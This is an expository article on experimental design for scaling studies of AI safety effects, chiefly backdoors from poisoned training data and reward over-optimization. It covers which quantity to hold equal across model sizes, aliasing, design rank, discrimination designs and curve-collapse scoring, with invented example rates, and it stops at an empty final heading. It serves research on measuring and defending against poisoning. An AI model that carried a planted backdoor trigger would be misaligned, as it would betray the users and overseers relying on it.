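# Crossed experimental designs for finding which quantity governs a safety effect as models scale

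## What is held equal when a safety effect is compared across model sizes

Safety researchers often train one kind of language model at several sizes to see whether an unwanted behaviour gets stronger or weaker as the models grow. The behaviour might be a backdoor, which is a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. It might also be over-optimization, in which training against a reward model (a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge) raises the score while the quality of the answers falls. The safety effect is the outcome they measure, such as how often the backdoor fires or how far quality falls. They use several sizes because training the largest models repeatedly is too expensive, so much of what researchers know about those models in advance comes from small ones.

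Developers usually train a larger model on more text, for more steps and with far more computation than a smaller one. If someone has tampered with a constant fraction of the text, the larger model has also been trained on more tampered text. Researchers therefore have to specify what is held equal between the two models before they can say whether the effect grows with size. The normalization is the quantity a researcher uses to match runs of different sizes, and there are several reasonable candidates. In a crossed experimental design, the researcher varies model size and these candidates independently, then checks which candidate, when held equal, gives results that agree across sizes.

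### The candidates

The size of a model, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. At each training step, the optimizer updates the parameters using a batch of B tokens, so a run has S = D/B steps. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about 6ND. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about 2N operations, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters, takes about 4N more.

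Two further quantities describe the special data, such as the poisoned documents in a backdoor experiment. The dose, k, is the number of special examples (or their tokens) that a model has seen. The share, k/D, is the dose divided by the size of the whole training set, counted in the same unit.

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, and that gives one more candidate: how far training has moved the model from where it began. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

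D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π₀ is the starting model, π the trained one, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of how much more likely training has made them on a log scale. If a model can give only two answers, and training raises the probability of one of them from 10% to 80%, the divergence is about 1.36 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put KL divergence on the horizontal axis of their over-optimization curves. They also warned against using it to compare different methods of optimization, because reinforcement learning uses up far more of it than sampling several answers and keeping the best one.

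The experimenter chooses tokens, batch size and dose before the run, but can only measure KL divergence and loss (the model's prediction error) from the trained model. This means the experimenter can't directly set a KL divergence of, say, 5 nats, and the number of steps needed to reach it depends on other settings. For example, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a stronger KL penalty can mean more steps before the model reaches a given KL divergence.

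### One pair of runs, three verdicts

A 1B model (one billion parameters) might train on 20 billion tokens and a 10B model on 200 billion, both with batches of 1 million tokens. Each gets 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb that goes back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how best to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Runs that keep this ratio constant lie on a fixed tokens-per-parameter line.

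| | 1B model | 10B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens D | 20 billion | 200 billion |
| Steps S = D/B | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Compute C ≈ 6ND | 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations | 1.2 × 10²² operations |
| Dose at a share of 0.001% | 200,000 tokens | 2 million tokens |
| Share at a dose of 200,000 tokens | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

A model with ten times the parameters is trained for ten times as many steps and uses a hundred times the compute. The larger model therefore receives ten times the dose if the share is held equal, or a tenth of the share if the dose is held equal.

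Now suppose that the special text makes up 0.001% of both models' training data and is spread evenly through each run, and that the experimenter tests the backdoor at several points during training. The rates below are invented.

| Reading | Steps | Compute | Special tokens seen | Backdoor rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, end of run | 20,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | 40% |
| 10B, first reading | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20,000 | 5% |
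| 10B, second reading | 20,000 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 200,000 | 40% |
| 10B, end of run | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2 million | 80% |

Three people can compare the same models, do the arithmetic correctly, and reach different conclusions because they hold different quantities equal. One compares the models at equal compute, finds 40% against 5%, and reports that larger models are safer. Another compares them at equal steps, finds equal rates, and reports that size makes no difference. The third compares the finished runs, in which the share was identical throughout, finds 40% against 80%, and reports that larger models are less safe.

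The invented rates depend only on the dose, but these two runs can't establish that, because steps, total tokens and dose rise together from one run to the other. The three are aliased, so no analysis of this data can separate them. A third run would help, in which a 10B model sees only 200,000 special tokens among its 200 billion. It should finish at 40% if the dose determines the rate, at 80% if the number of steps does, and somewhere below 40% if the extra clean text weakens the backdoor.

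The appropriate comparison depends on the threat. An attacker who can plant a few hundred web pages contributes the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model trained on them, so that number should be held equal. Contamination that makes up a steady fraction of the web grows with the training set, so an equal share is the natural comparison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed a fixed share. This makes attacks on large models look impractical, because even a tiny percentage of a huge corpus is a lot of text. Their own experiments suggested that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow.

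The distinction between an equal share of the training data and an equal dose was also easier to miss a few years ago, because large models were trained on about the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) at 300 billion tokens each, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) at 270 billion. When training data grows with model size, an equal share gives larger models a larger dose.

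That change in practice came out of a dispute over what to hold fixed. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of varying sizes and training lengths and found that both should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments, which used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for all models. The learning rate is the size of each correction, and it normally shrinks over the run. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model of the same size whose schedule ends at that point, so measuring loss partway through a long run makes short runs look worse than they are. To test their answer, Hoffmann and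 colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as Gopher, and it did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

The same objection applies to the invented table. Its "no different" result comes from comparing a 1B model that has finished its schedule with a 10B model whose second reading was taken a tenth of the way through. Post-training can also change the result. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), an equal share of poisoned tokens had a roughly stable effect across sizes in base models, but larger models kept less of that effect after instruction tuning.

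### Crossing the factors

Agricultural statisticians faced the same problem. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, imagines one researcher looking for the best variety of a new crop while another looks for the best fertilizer. The second researcher tests fertilizers on a single variety. The first then finds that a different variety is much better, and nobody knows whether the fertilizer results apply to it. The variety results are also in doubt, because those trials all used a level of fertilizer that the second researcher does not plan to recommend. They could have avoided both problems by growing every variety at every level of fertilizer.

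That is a factorial, or crossed, design, in which each level of one factor occurs together with several levels of the others. Yates credits its modern development mainly to the statistician Ronald Fisher. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) had argued against the popular maxim that experimenters should ask one question at a time, partly because crossed designs are more efficient. In a crossed design, every plot is used to compare both varieties and fertilizers.

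Factors can also modify each other. Yates works through a trial on peas with four treatments, each on six plots. The total yields were 317.3 pounds with neither nitrogen nor potash, 365.1 with nitrogen alone, 307.5 with potash alone and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 pounds without potash and 19.6 with it. The main effect of nitrogen is the average of these two gains, 33.7 pounds. The interaction is half the difference between them, −14.1 pounds, and measures how far the response to one factor depends on the other. If that dependence is real, a researcher who tried nitrogen only on land already treated with potash would have called the response trivial. But it may not be real, because Yates found that the interaction was not statistically significant given the scatter between plots. In model training, the counterpart of that scatter is the noise floor, the spread between runs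 that differ only in random seed.

The translation to language models is direct. A combination of levels, such as a 10B model with 200 billion tokens and a dose of 200,000, is a cell, and the experimenter trains it with one or more seeds. Suppose the dose stays at 200,000 special tokens in every cell, and only size and total tokens vary (the rates are again invented):

| | 20 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
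|---|---|---|
| 1B model | 40% | 20% |
| 10B model | 40% | 40% |

Someone who starts from the 1B model with 20 billion tokens and changes one factor at a time trains models for only three of these four cells. In those three, a larger model makes no difference and more clean text halves the rate. The fourth cell's rate is 40%, twice the 20% those results would suggest, because clean text dilutes the backdoor only in the small model. The main effect of the extra text is −10 points (the average of −20 in the small model and 0 in the large one), and the interaction is +10. The missing cell matters most because large models are trained on a lot of text.

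The fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) show an interaction of this general kind. Adding clean examples lowered the effect when there were 500 poisoned examples, but did not clearly lower it when there were 1,500.

"Scale" can refer to model size, training data or both, and the two can have different effects. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured how far models lag on regional varieties of English compared with US English. When they increased model size and held the number of training tokens fixed, the gaps shifted. When they increased the tokens for a single small architecture of 40 million parameters, performance on all varieties improved together and the gaps stayed the same. This is good evidence that size and data affect the gaps differently, but each series of runs changed only one factor, so they don't show whether more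 data would also preserve the gaps in a much bigger model. The same researchers tracked how much probability models give to statements associated with AI risk. Statements about self-improvement, influence and self-replication became more likely with compute, while statements about scheming and resisting correction mostly did not. These trends come from compute-optimal runs, where size and tokens grow together, so they don't show which of the two is responsible.

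### What a collapse would mean

When a safety effect is plotted against the right normalized quantity, the curves for different model sizes should fall on a single curve, which is called a collapse. Kaplan and colleagues give an example from ordinary scaling research. When they plotted loss against total parameter count, models with different numbers of layers followed different curves, and depth seemed to matter a good deal. After they excluded the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the curves converged to one trend, except for models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. Much of the apparent effect of depth had come from including the embedding parameters in the count.

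The term "collapse" comes from physics, where measurements on systems of different sizes can fall on one curve after rescaling. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same for the loss curves of neural networks. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the finding to families of language models. They divided each model's loss by its final loss, plotted it against the fraction of training completed, and got roughly one curve for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. The curves matched only when the models had the same tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same span of past updates over which the optimizer effectively averages. The curves of the Llama-2 models, which differ in tokens per parameter, did not match. The common curve also made it possible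 to spot a numerical fault in one run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model well before the raw loss began to rise, because the fault caused the run to drift off the curve.

Bergsma and colleagues also rescaled the vertical axis, so their collapse shows only that the curves have the same shape. And a collapse across runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters can't show which quantity governs the effect, because many of the candidates change together in those runs. A more useful result for a safety researcher would be that the backdoor rates themselves coincide when plotted against a candidate such as dose, in runs where dose and the other candidates varied separately.

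Knowing which quantity governs the effect would help predict it in larger models. A 100B model at 20 tokens per parameter needs 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, ten thousand times the compute of the 1B run. If crossed runs at 1B and 10B showed that the backdoor rate depends on dose alone and reaches 40% at 200,000 special tokens, the forecast for the 100B model at that dose would also be 40%, even though the special tokens would make up only 0.00001% of its training data. If share were the governing quantity, the same 200,000 tokens would be a hundred times more dilute than in the 1B run and might have no effect. The two forecasts would lead a developer to very different decisions about how thoroughly to filter a training set.

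Such a forecast assumes that what held from 1B to 10B still holds at 100B, and it covers only doses that the smaller runs tried. At a share of 0.001%, the 100B model would see 20 million special tokens, ten times the largest dose in the example, and the curve can't predict the effect of that dose even if the smaller models' curves coincided perfectly. The curves may also fail to coincide on any of the candidate quantities. That would be a finding too, since size may matter in its own right. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss from fewer tokens, and a model that learns faster from ordinary text could well learn faster from poisoned text.

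## Which candidate quantities a design can tell apart

Before training any models, a researcher can work out which candidate quantities a planned set of runs could tell apart. The calculation needs only the runs' settings (model size, tokens, batch size and dose), because these determine which quantities are aliased, regardless of the results.

### The table of weights

The candidates that an experimenter can set are products or quotients of four numbers: model size N, training tokens D, batch size B and dose k. The logarithm of each candidate is therefore a weighted sum of log N, log D, log B and log k, plus a constant, and can be written as a row of four weights. For training compute C, log C is log N + log D plus a constant, so the row is (1, 1, 0, 0).

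| Candidate | log N | log D | log B | log k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, S = D/B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tokens, D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute, C ≈ 6ND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dose, k | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share, k/D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dose per parameter, k/N | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new entry, dose per parameter, would be the natural candidate if a bigger model needed proportionally more special examples to learn the same behaviour. KL divergence and loss have no row because nobody knows their values until training ends.

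The change in a candidate's logarithm between two runs is the weighted sum of the changes in log N, log D, log k and log B. Between the 1B and 10B models with equal shares in the previous section, N, D and k all rise tenfold, which is one unit each in base-10 logarithms, and B stays the same. Steps, tokens and dose therefore each rise by one unit, compute rises by two, and share and dose per parameter don't change.

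The weights for dose and share differ only in the log D column. If every run in an experiment has the same D, share is dose divided by a constant, so curves that coincide when plotted against one will also coincide when plotted against the other. An experiment can separate two candidates only if its runs vary in a direction where the candidates' weights differ.

That condition is necessary but not sufficient. Compute and tokens have different weights on log N, and N does vary along a fixed tokens-per-parameter line. But at 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND equals 0.3D² in every run, so plotting the results against compute instead of tokens only stretches the axis. The runs therefore have to vary in at least two independent directions, and the change in the log of one candidate must not be the same multiple of the change in the log of the other throughout. The simplest way to guarantee this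 is to include a pair of runs that match on one candidate and differ on the other.

Checkpoints from a single run show the effect at different token counts while model size stays the same, without extra training runs. They don't help with every pair of candidates, though. If the experimenter spreads the special text evenly through the run, dose rises in proportion to tokens, and the two remain aliased no matter how many checkpoints are measured.

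### The dose needed for a given effect

Comparing candidates one pair at a time gets tedious, and the truth may lie between them. It is more useful to pick a level of the safety effect, say a backdoor that fires 40% of the time, and ask what dose k* produces it in a model of size N trained on D tokens. A simple working assumption is a power law:

k* = c · N^b · D^a,

or, in logarithms, log k* = log c + b log N + a log D. If a = b = 0, the required dose is the same everywhere and dose alone governs the effect. If a = 1 and b = 0, the required dose grows in proportion to the training set, which means that share governs it. Dose per parameter corresponds to a = 0 and b = 1. With values in between, no row of the table gives a collapse, but plotting the effect against k/(N^b D^a) does, provided the curves differ only in where they sit along the dose axis.

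Now put every run on the line D = 20N. The formula becomes

k* = c · 20^a · N^(a+b).

The runs show how k* changes with N, which determines a + b but not a or b separately. If k* is the same at every size, then a + b = 0, and a = 0.5 with b = −0.5 fits exactly as well as a = b = 0.

For backdoors, two effects of scale could cancel. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models train on more clean data, which could dilute the poison (a positive a), but also need fewer examples to learn (a negative b). It therefore matters that the same experiments included some models trained on half and on double the usual number of tokens.

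A flat result along the line is consistent with both readings, but they predict different doses for models off the line. If a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the required dose grows with the square root of D/N, so poisoning a small model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the usual ratio, would take ten times the dose. If a = b = 0, the required dose would stay the same.

Researchers have separated the two exponents in work on critical batch size, which is roughly the point above which a bigger batch stops reducing the number of training steps in proportion. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) first increased model size and data together and found that the critical batch size rose. It rose by a similar amount when only the data grew, and hardly changed when only the model grew. In the notation above, a accounted for nearly all of a + b. With only the joint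 series, it would have seemed reasonable to conclude that bigger models can use bigger batches.

### Finding the rank and repairing it

The problem is easy to check with the design matrix, which has one row per cell and one column per unknown (here log c, b and a). To keep the numbers small, let n be log₁₀ of model size in units of 1B, and d be log₁₀ of training tokens in units of 20 billion. The required doses are invented, and finding each one would take runs at several doses.

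| Cell | Constant | n | d | Required dose k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B, 2 billion tokens | 1 | −1 | −1 | 200,000 |
| 1B, 20 billion tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 10B, 200 billion tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200,000 |

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of columns in which none can be built from the others. The columns for n and d are identical, so the rank is 2, which is too low to determine all three unknowns. Any pair with b = −a reproduces all three doses exactly. Adding a 100B model trained on 2 trillion tokens would be very expensive and would leave the rank at 2, because its row, (1, 2, 2), also has equal entries for n and d.

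Adding one cell off the line raises the rank to 3. For example, a 1B model trained on 200 billion tokens contributes the row (1, 0, 1). If this model also needs 200,000 special tokens, then a = 0 and b = 0. If it needs about 632,000, then a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. If it needs 2 million, then a = 1 and b = −1, which means that clean text dilutes the poison in full proportion and increasing model size by the same factor exactly offsets the dilution. A 10B model trained on 20 billion tokens would also raise the rank to 3.

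A design with a single off-line cell relies on the assumption that dilution works the same way at every size. That assumption fails in the earlier invented table, where clean text weakened the backdoor only in the small model. Testing the assumption requires an off-line cell at a second size.

A family of models can have several tokens-per-parameter ratios and still fail to separate the two exponents. Suppose it uses 20 tokens per parameter at 1B, 40 at 10B and 80 at 100B. Log D still rises by 1.3 units for every unit of log N, so the runs determine only b + 1.3a, and the rank is again 2. Any family in which one recipe sets the number of tokens from the model size follows a single path through the grid. A path that is straight on logarithmic axes aliases the two exponents completely, and a curved path separates them only through its departure from a straight line.

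A design can have full rank and still be almost useless. Suppose each measured k* has a standard error of 0.1 in log₁₀, or about 26%. Two cells of the same size whose token counts differ by a factor R then estimate the exponent a with a standard error of 0.14/log₁₀R. If R = 4, as with half and double the usual tokens, the standard error is 0.23, so a true exponent of 0.3 could easily look like zero with only one such pair. If R = 20, it falls to 0.11. More sizes and more seeds help, but spreading the token counts further apart is the most direct fix.

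### Steps and tokens at a fixed batch size

A design also can't tell steps from tokens when every run uses the same batch size, because the logarithm of steps is then the logarithm of tokens minus a constant. The experimenter can separate them by repeating a cell with a different batch size. For example, 20 billion tokens take 5,000 steps in batches of 4 million tokens, but 20,000 steps in batches of 1 million. The number of steps might matter for a backdoor because training on the same backdoor examples in fewer, larger batches means fewer separate updates on them.

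*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) shows how much one extra batch size can help when the outcome is ordinary loss. Schaipp starts from the usual scaling law, which has one term for model size (N) and one for training tokens (D), and splits the token term into a part that falls as batch size grows and a part that falls as the number of steps grows. The fitted law then implies a best batch size for any token budget, and on a training set of 246 runs that optimum grew as D^0.566. Schaipp also fitted the law to smaller subsets of the runs. With two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of N and D (68 runs), the exponent was 0.555. With only one (34 runs), it was 0.475, and Schaipp no longer counts the result as the same law.

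The single batch size in that last test was drawn at random for each combination, so it still varied between cells and the aliasing wasn't exact. It would be exact in a safety experiment that held batch size constant throughout. Schaipp's data also included a sweep of learning rates for every combination, from which he kept the best. Without this step, the effect of changing the batch size would be confused with the effect of an unsuitable learning rate.

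### Nearly aliased: the evidence from ordinary scaling laws

Most scaling laws for loss add their terms together instead of multiplying them, and this changes the problem from complete aliasing to something slightly milder. The most thorough study of it comes from Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. One of the laws they examine is the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used,

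L = E + F/N^α + G/D^β,

where E is the loss that no amount of size or data removes, and F and G set how much of the rest comes from limited size and limited data. With D = rN, for a fixed ratio r, the last term becomes G·r^(−β)/N^β. If α and β are equal, the two terms have the same shape and merge into (F + G·r^(−α))/N^α. The runs determine the sum in the brackets and say nothing about how it divides.

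The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, about 0.34 and 0.28, are not quite equal. The ratio of the two terms therefore scales as N^0.06, so it changes by only 15% when N grows tenfold. A fit along one line has to separate the contributions of size and data using this small change, despite noise.

Statisticians measure this with a condition number. Its square root is the ratio of the uncertainty in the worst-determined combination of F and G to that in the best-determined one, so a condition number of 100 means the uncertainty is about ten times as wide. Along a single line, the part of the data term that isn't a copy of the size term is proportional to the gap ε = |α − β|. The information about how the loss divides between the two terms depends on the square of that part, so the condition number grows as 1/ε², and halving the gap quadruples it. For the 14 model sizes that Kricheli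 and colleagues trained, with ratios of 1 to 20, it is between 1,000 and 10,000 when only F and G are unknown. In their numerical checks, the conditioning worsens much faster as the gap closes when the exponents are also unknown.

Such a fit can look excellent because it matches the training runs closely and its errors appear only elsewhere. DataDecide trained a public suite of models at 100 tokens per parameter and tried a two-variable law with five parameters, but its predictions for the 1B models had a relative error of 230.8%. A law in compute alone had an error of 6.5%. When all the runs lie on one line, it is better to fit one variable and state that only one was fitted.

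#### The two-ratio recipe

As a remedy, Kricheli and colleagues propose training at two tokens-per-parameter ratios, r, that are far apart, with half the runs at each and the same wide range of model sizes at both. As a quick screen for choosing the ratios, they suggest that the variance of r^(−β) across them should be at least (1 + the mean of r^(−2β))²/100 to bring the condition number down to about 100.

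With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 400 give r^(−β) values of 0.43 and 0.19. Their variance of 0.0151 is above the threshold of 0.0123, so the pair passes. Ratios of 20 and 100 give 0.43 and 0.28, and that pair fails because its variance of 0.0061 is below the threshold of 0.0128. The screen is only approximate. For ten of the sizes they trained, Kricheli and colleagues calculate exact condition numbers of 27 and 80, both under 100. They advise researchers to compute the exact figure for the planned runs and rely on it.

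Adding a third ratio between the two makes the screening figure worse for the same number of runs. It is still worth including if the budget allows, because a trend can always be fitted through two points, and a third can reveal that the assumed law has the wrong shape.

#### How published designs fare

Kricheli and colleagues then applied the screen to the literature. Of 206 candidate papers, 24 fitted a law in both size and data and reported enough detail to reconstruct the ratios. Eleven passed at a target of 100 and 13 failed, including three that used a single ratio.

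That split is only a rough scorecard. Using one common exponent for every paper changes it to 14 passes and 10 failures, and weighting each run as in the underlying proof would make it 9 and 15. Most of the failures miss the target by less than a factor of four. A design that fails can still support a good forecast. The OLMo ladder, a series of small models trained at ratios from 20 to 200, fails the screen, yet its developers predicted the task loss of a 7B and a 13B model well outside that range with errors of 5.2% and 6.6%. Passing also doesn't guarantee a stable estimate. The runs of Hoffmann and colleagues pass easily, but the data exponent moved from 0.285 to 0.366 when other researchers refitted a digitized copy of them.

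#### What the 97.3% figure compares

The main experiment compared two designs, using models of 5 million to 77 million parameters and five text collections. One design used ten model sizes at each of 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens. Kricheli and colleagues fitted four scaling laws to the results of each design and tested the predictions on models that neither fit had used. The laws fitted to the crossed design predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and their typical error was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the other design.

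Both designs were crossed, so this result does not show that crossed designs beat designs on a single line. The losing design crossed size against ratio, but its ratios spanned only a factor of 5, while those of the winning grid ran from about 0.2 to 55, a factor of more than 250. Part of the test set also favoured the grid. The grid won 72.1% of comparisons on the test models that continued the losing design's own ratios, and 98.7% on the rest. The 1,500 comparisons are far from 1,500 independent experiments, because they reuse the same trained models with different random starts for the curve fitting. In a smaller preliminary trial at ratios of 10 to 15, closer to what developers use, the grid won 19 of 30, which is compatible with chance.

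The reanalysis of other people's models is less encouraging. Kricheli and colleagues collected ten public releases with usable losses and drew two kinds of subset, equal in size, from each. One kind came from a narrow band of ratios, within a factor of two, and the other was spread over sizes and token counts. At the target of 100, the spread-out subsets predicted better in 47% of comparisons on the five releases of fully trained models (984 runs) and in 50% on all ten.

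The most likely explanation is that these subsets were too narrow for the contrast to matter, since none from the five fully trained releases met the target of 100. Some evidence supports this. On those five releases, the relative error of the narrow-band subset rose by 40% for every tenfold advantage the other subset had on the screen. On all ten releases, it rose by 4%, with an interval that includes zero. Kricheli and colleagues also disclose that they amended the analysis plan six times, including four times after seeing earlier results. The question remains open for models of 1B and above.

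When someone plans a safety experiment, the spread of the ratios matters more than whether the design counts as crossed. The rank argument applies to safety outcomes because it depends only on which runs the experimenter chose. The condition numbers can't be reused, because all of this work measures pretraining loss and they depend on the exponents of the loss law. Nobody knows the corresponding exponents for a backdoor or for over-optimization.

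### Placing runs where the rival explanations disagree

A grid covers the space evenly, whichever quantities the researcher suspects. A researcher who has narrowed the question to a few candidates can do better by choosing the runs for which those candidates predict the most different results. Hunter and Reiner (1965) proposed fitting two rival models to the existing data and running the next experiment where their predictions differ most. Box and Hill (1967) extended the idea to several models, giving more weight to those that earlier results made more probable and allowing for the uncertainty in each prediction.

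Suppose a researcher trains a 1B model on 20 billion tokens at three doses and finds backdoor rates of 5% with 20,000 special tokens, 40% with 200,000 and 80% with 2 million. Because model size and total tokens never changed, dose, share and dose per parameter all fit these results perfectly. Here is what each predicts for some possible next runs.

| Next run | Special tokens | If dose governs | If share governs | If dose per parameter governs |
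|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 200 billion tokens | 2 million | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 10B, 20 billion tokens | 2 million | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 10B, 200 billion tokens | 2 million | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1B, 200 billion tokens | 200,000 | 40% | 5% | 80% |

The 10B model on 200 billion tokens can't separate share from dose per parameter, even though it is the natural next step along the line and uses by far the most compute of any run in the table. The three explanations' predictions for the heavily trained 0.1B model differ by at least 35 points, and that run uses only as much compute as one of the original 1B runs. But 2,000 tokens per parameter is unusual, and the model might behave oddly for reasons that none of the three explanations covers. A rate of 20% would suggest that some other factor is involved.

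Atkinson and Fedorov gave the idea its standard form in 1975, known as T-optimality. The researcher assumes that one model, η₁, is true with known parameters θ₁, and chooses the runs xᵢ, and the fraction wᵢ of the effort to spend on each, so as to maximize

T = min over θ₂ of Σ wᵢ [η₁(xᵢ, θ₁) − η₂(xᵢ, θ₂)]².

Taking the minimum over θ₂ gives the rival model η₂ its best possible fit, so T is the misfit that remains. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) describes the aim as making the sum of squares in a lack-of-fit test large. A larger misfit is easier to detect over the noise. In a comparison of two polynomial models, *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) found a clear gain in the power of the standard test.

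The strongest test of a candidate quantity is a pair of runs that match on it and differ on its rivals. The candidate must then predict the same result for both runs, so its supporters can't save it by refitting its curve. In the backdoor example, suppose the researcher had tried only the middle dose, 200,000 special tokens, and then trained a 1B model on 200 billion tokens with the same dose. If dose governs, the rate is 40% again. A supporter of share could answer that the effect happens to be flat between shares of 0.0001% and 0.001%, and the data wouldn't contradict this. If the second run had 2 million special tokens instead, its share would be the same as in the first, and share would have to predict a rate of 40% for both. A rate of 80% in the second run would then rule out share.

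T-optimality is partly circular because the researcher must assume the model that the experiment is meant to identify, including its parameters. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) therefore calls the resulting designs "locally" optimal. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) credits Atkinson and Fedorov, who recognized the problem, with proposing versions that average over plausible parameters or guard against the worst case. *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (2013) removes the need to pick one favoured model in advance, which suits a list of candidate normalizations better.

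The other drawback is that a design built to choose between named rivals may not be able to estimate anything else. *Optimal discrimination designs* shows that for nested linear models, where one model is a special case of the other, the best discriminating design usually has too few distinct points to estimate all the parameters of the larger model. "Dose alone" is such a special case of the k* formula. A few well-placed runs could reject it but leave a and b unknown, making it impossible to forecast the next model. It seems sensible to start with a small grid that has full rank and a wide spread of ratios, then place the remaining runs using the rivals' predictions. Only the grid would reveal true exponents such as a = 0.3 and b = −0.2, which match none of the named rivals.

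## How to measure whether curves collapse

Even when a design can separate the candidate quantities, a researcher still has to decide which axis makes the curves coincide. This is hard to judge by eye when the points are noisy and there are only a few model sizes. Physicists have long had the same problem with simulations, and their solution applies here with small changes.

### Finite-size scaling

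Physicists use finite-size scaling to study how a magnet loses its magnetization. They can only simulate small blocks of material, and blocks of different sizes give different curves near the critical temperature. The correlation length, which is the distance over which the atoms' magnetic directions are still related, grows as a power law as the temperature nears the critical point. A block's behavior depends on the ratio of its own length to the correlation length, so if the measurements are plotted against that ratio instead of temperature, the curves for all sizes should coincide.

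Bhattacharjee and Seno (2001), in *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, write the general form as

m(t, L) = L^p · f(t / L^q),

where m is the measured quantity, L the system's size, t the other variable, and f one curve shared by all sizes. For a backdoor, m would be the rate at which it fires, L the model size and t the dose. Setting p = 0 requires the rates themselves to coincide. Then q = 0 means that dose alone governs the effect, and q = 1 means that dose per parameter does.

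The quality of a collapse can be scored with a number instead of judged by eye. The measure takes one size's rescaled data as the reference curve, interpolates it at the positions of the other sizes' points and records the absolute gaps. It repeats this with each size as the reference and averages the results, using only regions where the sizes overlap. A perfect collapse gives zero, so the best exponents are those that minimize the measure. On a model whose exponents both have a known magnitude of 1, data from systems of 10 to 90 sites gave estimates of 0.997 ± 0.04 and 0.98 ± 0.06. The average gap at the best exponents was 0.057. It fell to 0.00035 with data generated from the exact scaling curve, so most of the gap came from small systems that don't quite follow the scaling law.

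This measure is in the units of the plot, which is a drawback for model training. When Bhattacharjee and Seno added random noise to their data, the measure rose even though the underlying curves had not changed. If two backdoor curves are 5 percentage points apart, you can't tell from the measure whether the gap is a real difference or random variation between seeds.

### A score in units of seed noise

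In *Low-temperature behavior of two-dimensional Gaussian Ising spin glasses*, Houdayer and Hartmann (2004) refined an earlier method that divides each gap by its expected error. The following procedure adapts their version to training runs.

1. Average the safety effect over the seeds in each cell, and plot the averages against the candidate quantity.
2. Keep a point only if, on that axis, it lies between two points of at least one other model size.
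3. Predict its value from the other sizes, using a straight line through the points on either side of it.
4. Square the gap between the measured and predicted values, and divide by the variance that seed noise alone would give that gap.
5. Average over all the points kept.

As a formula,

S = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − Yᵢ)² / (sᵢ² + uᵢ²),

where yᵢ is the measured average and sᵢ its standard error, Yᵢ is the prediction and uᵢ its standard error, and n is the number of points kept. Both standard errors come from the spread between seeds. The prediction needs its own error term because the other sizes' points are noisy too. A value near 1 means that the sizes agree to within the noise floor, and a much larger value means that they don't.

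Houdayer and Hartmann applied the score to a disordered magnet with sides of 10 to 75 sites. No exponent made the whole curves collapse. When they kept only systems with at least 35 sites per side and the part of the curve nearest the transition, the best exponent was 0.295, with a good score of 1.28. When they used a different part of the curve and systems with at least 25 sites per side, they got 0.38, with a poor score of 6.6. They suggest that this is why earlier papers had reported such high exponents. The score therefore depends on which points the researcher keeps, and current work still leaves that choice open. *Critical quench dynamics of Wegner's ℤ₂ gauge model* (2026) typically uses between 40 and 120 points for the same score, depending on the range and sizes kept. It's safer to fix the range before looking at the scores.

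### A worked example

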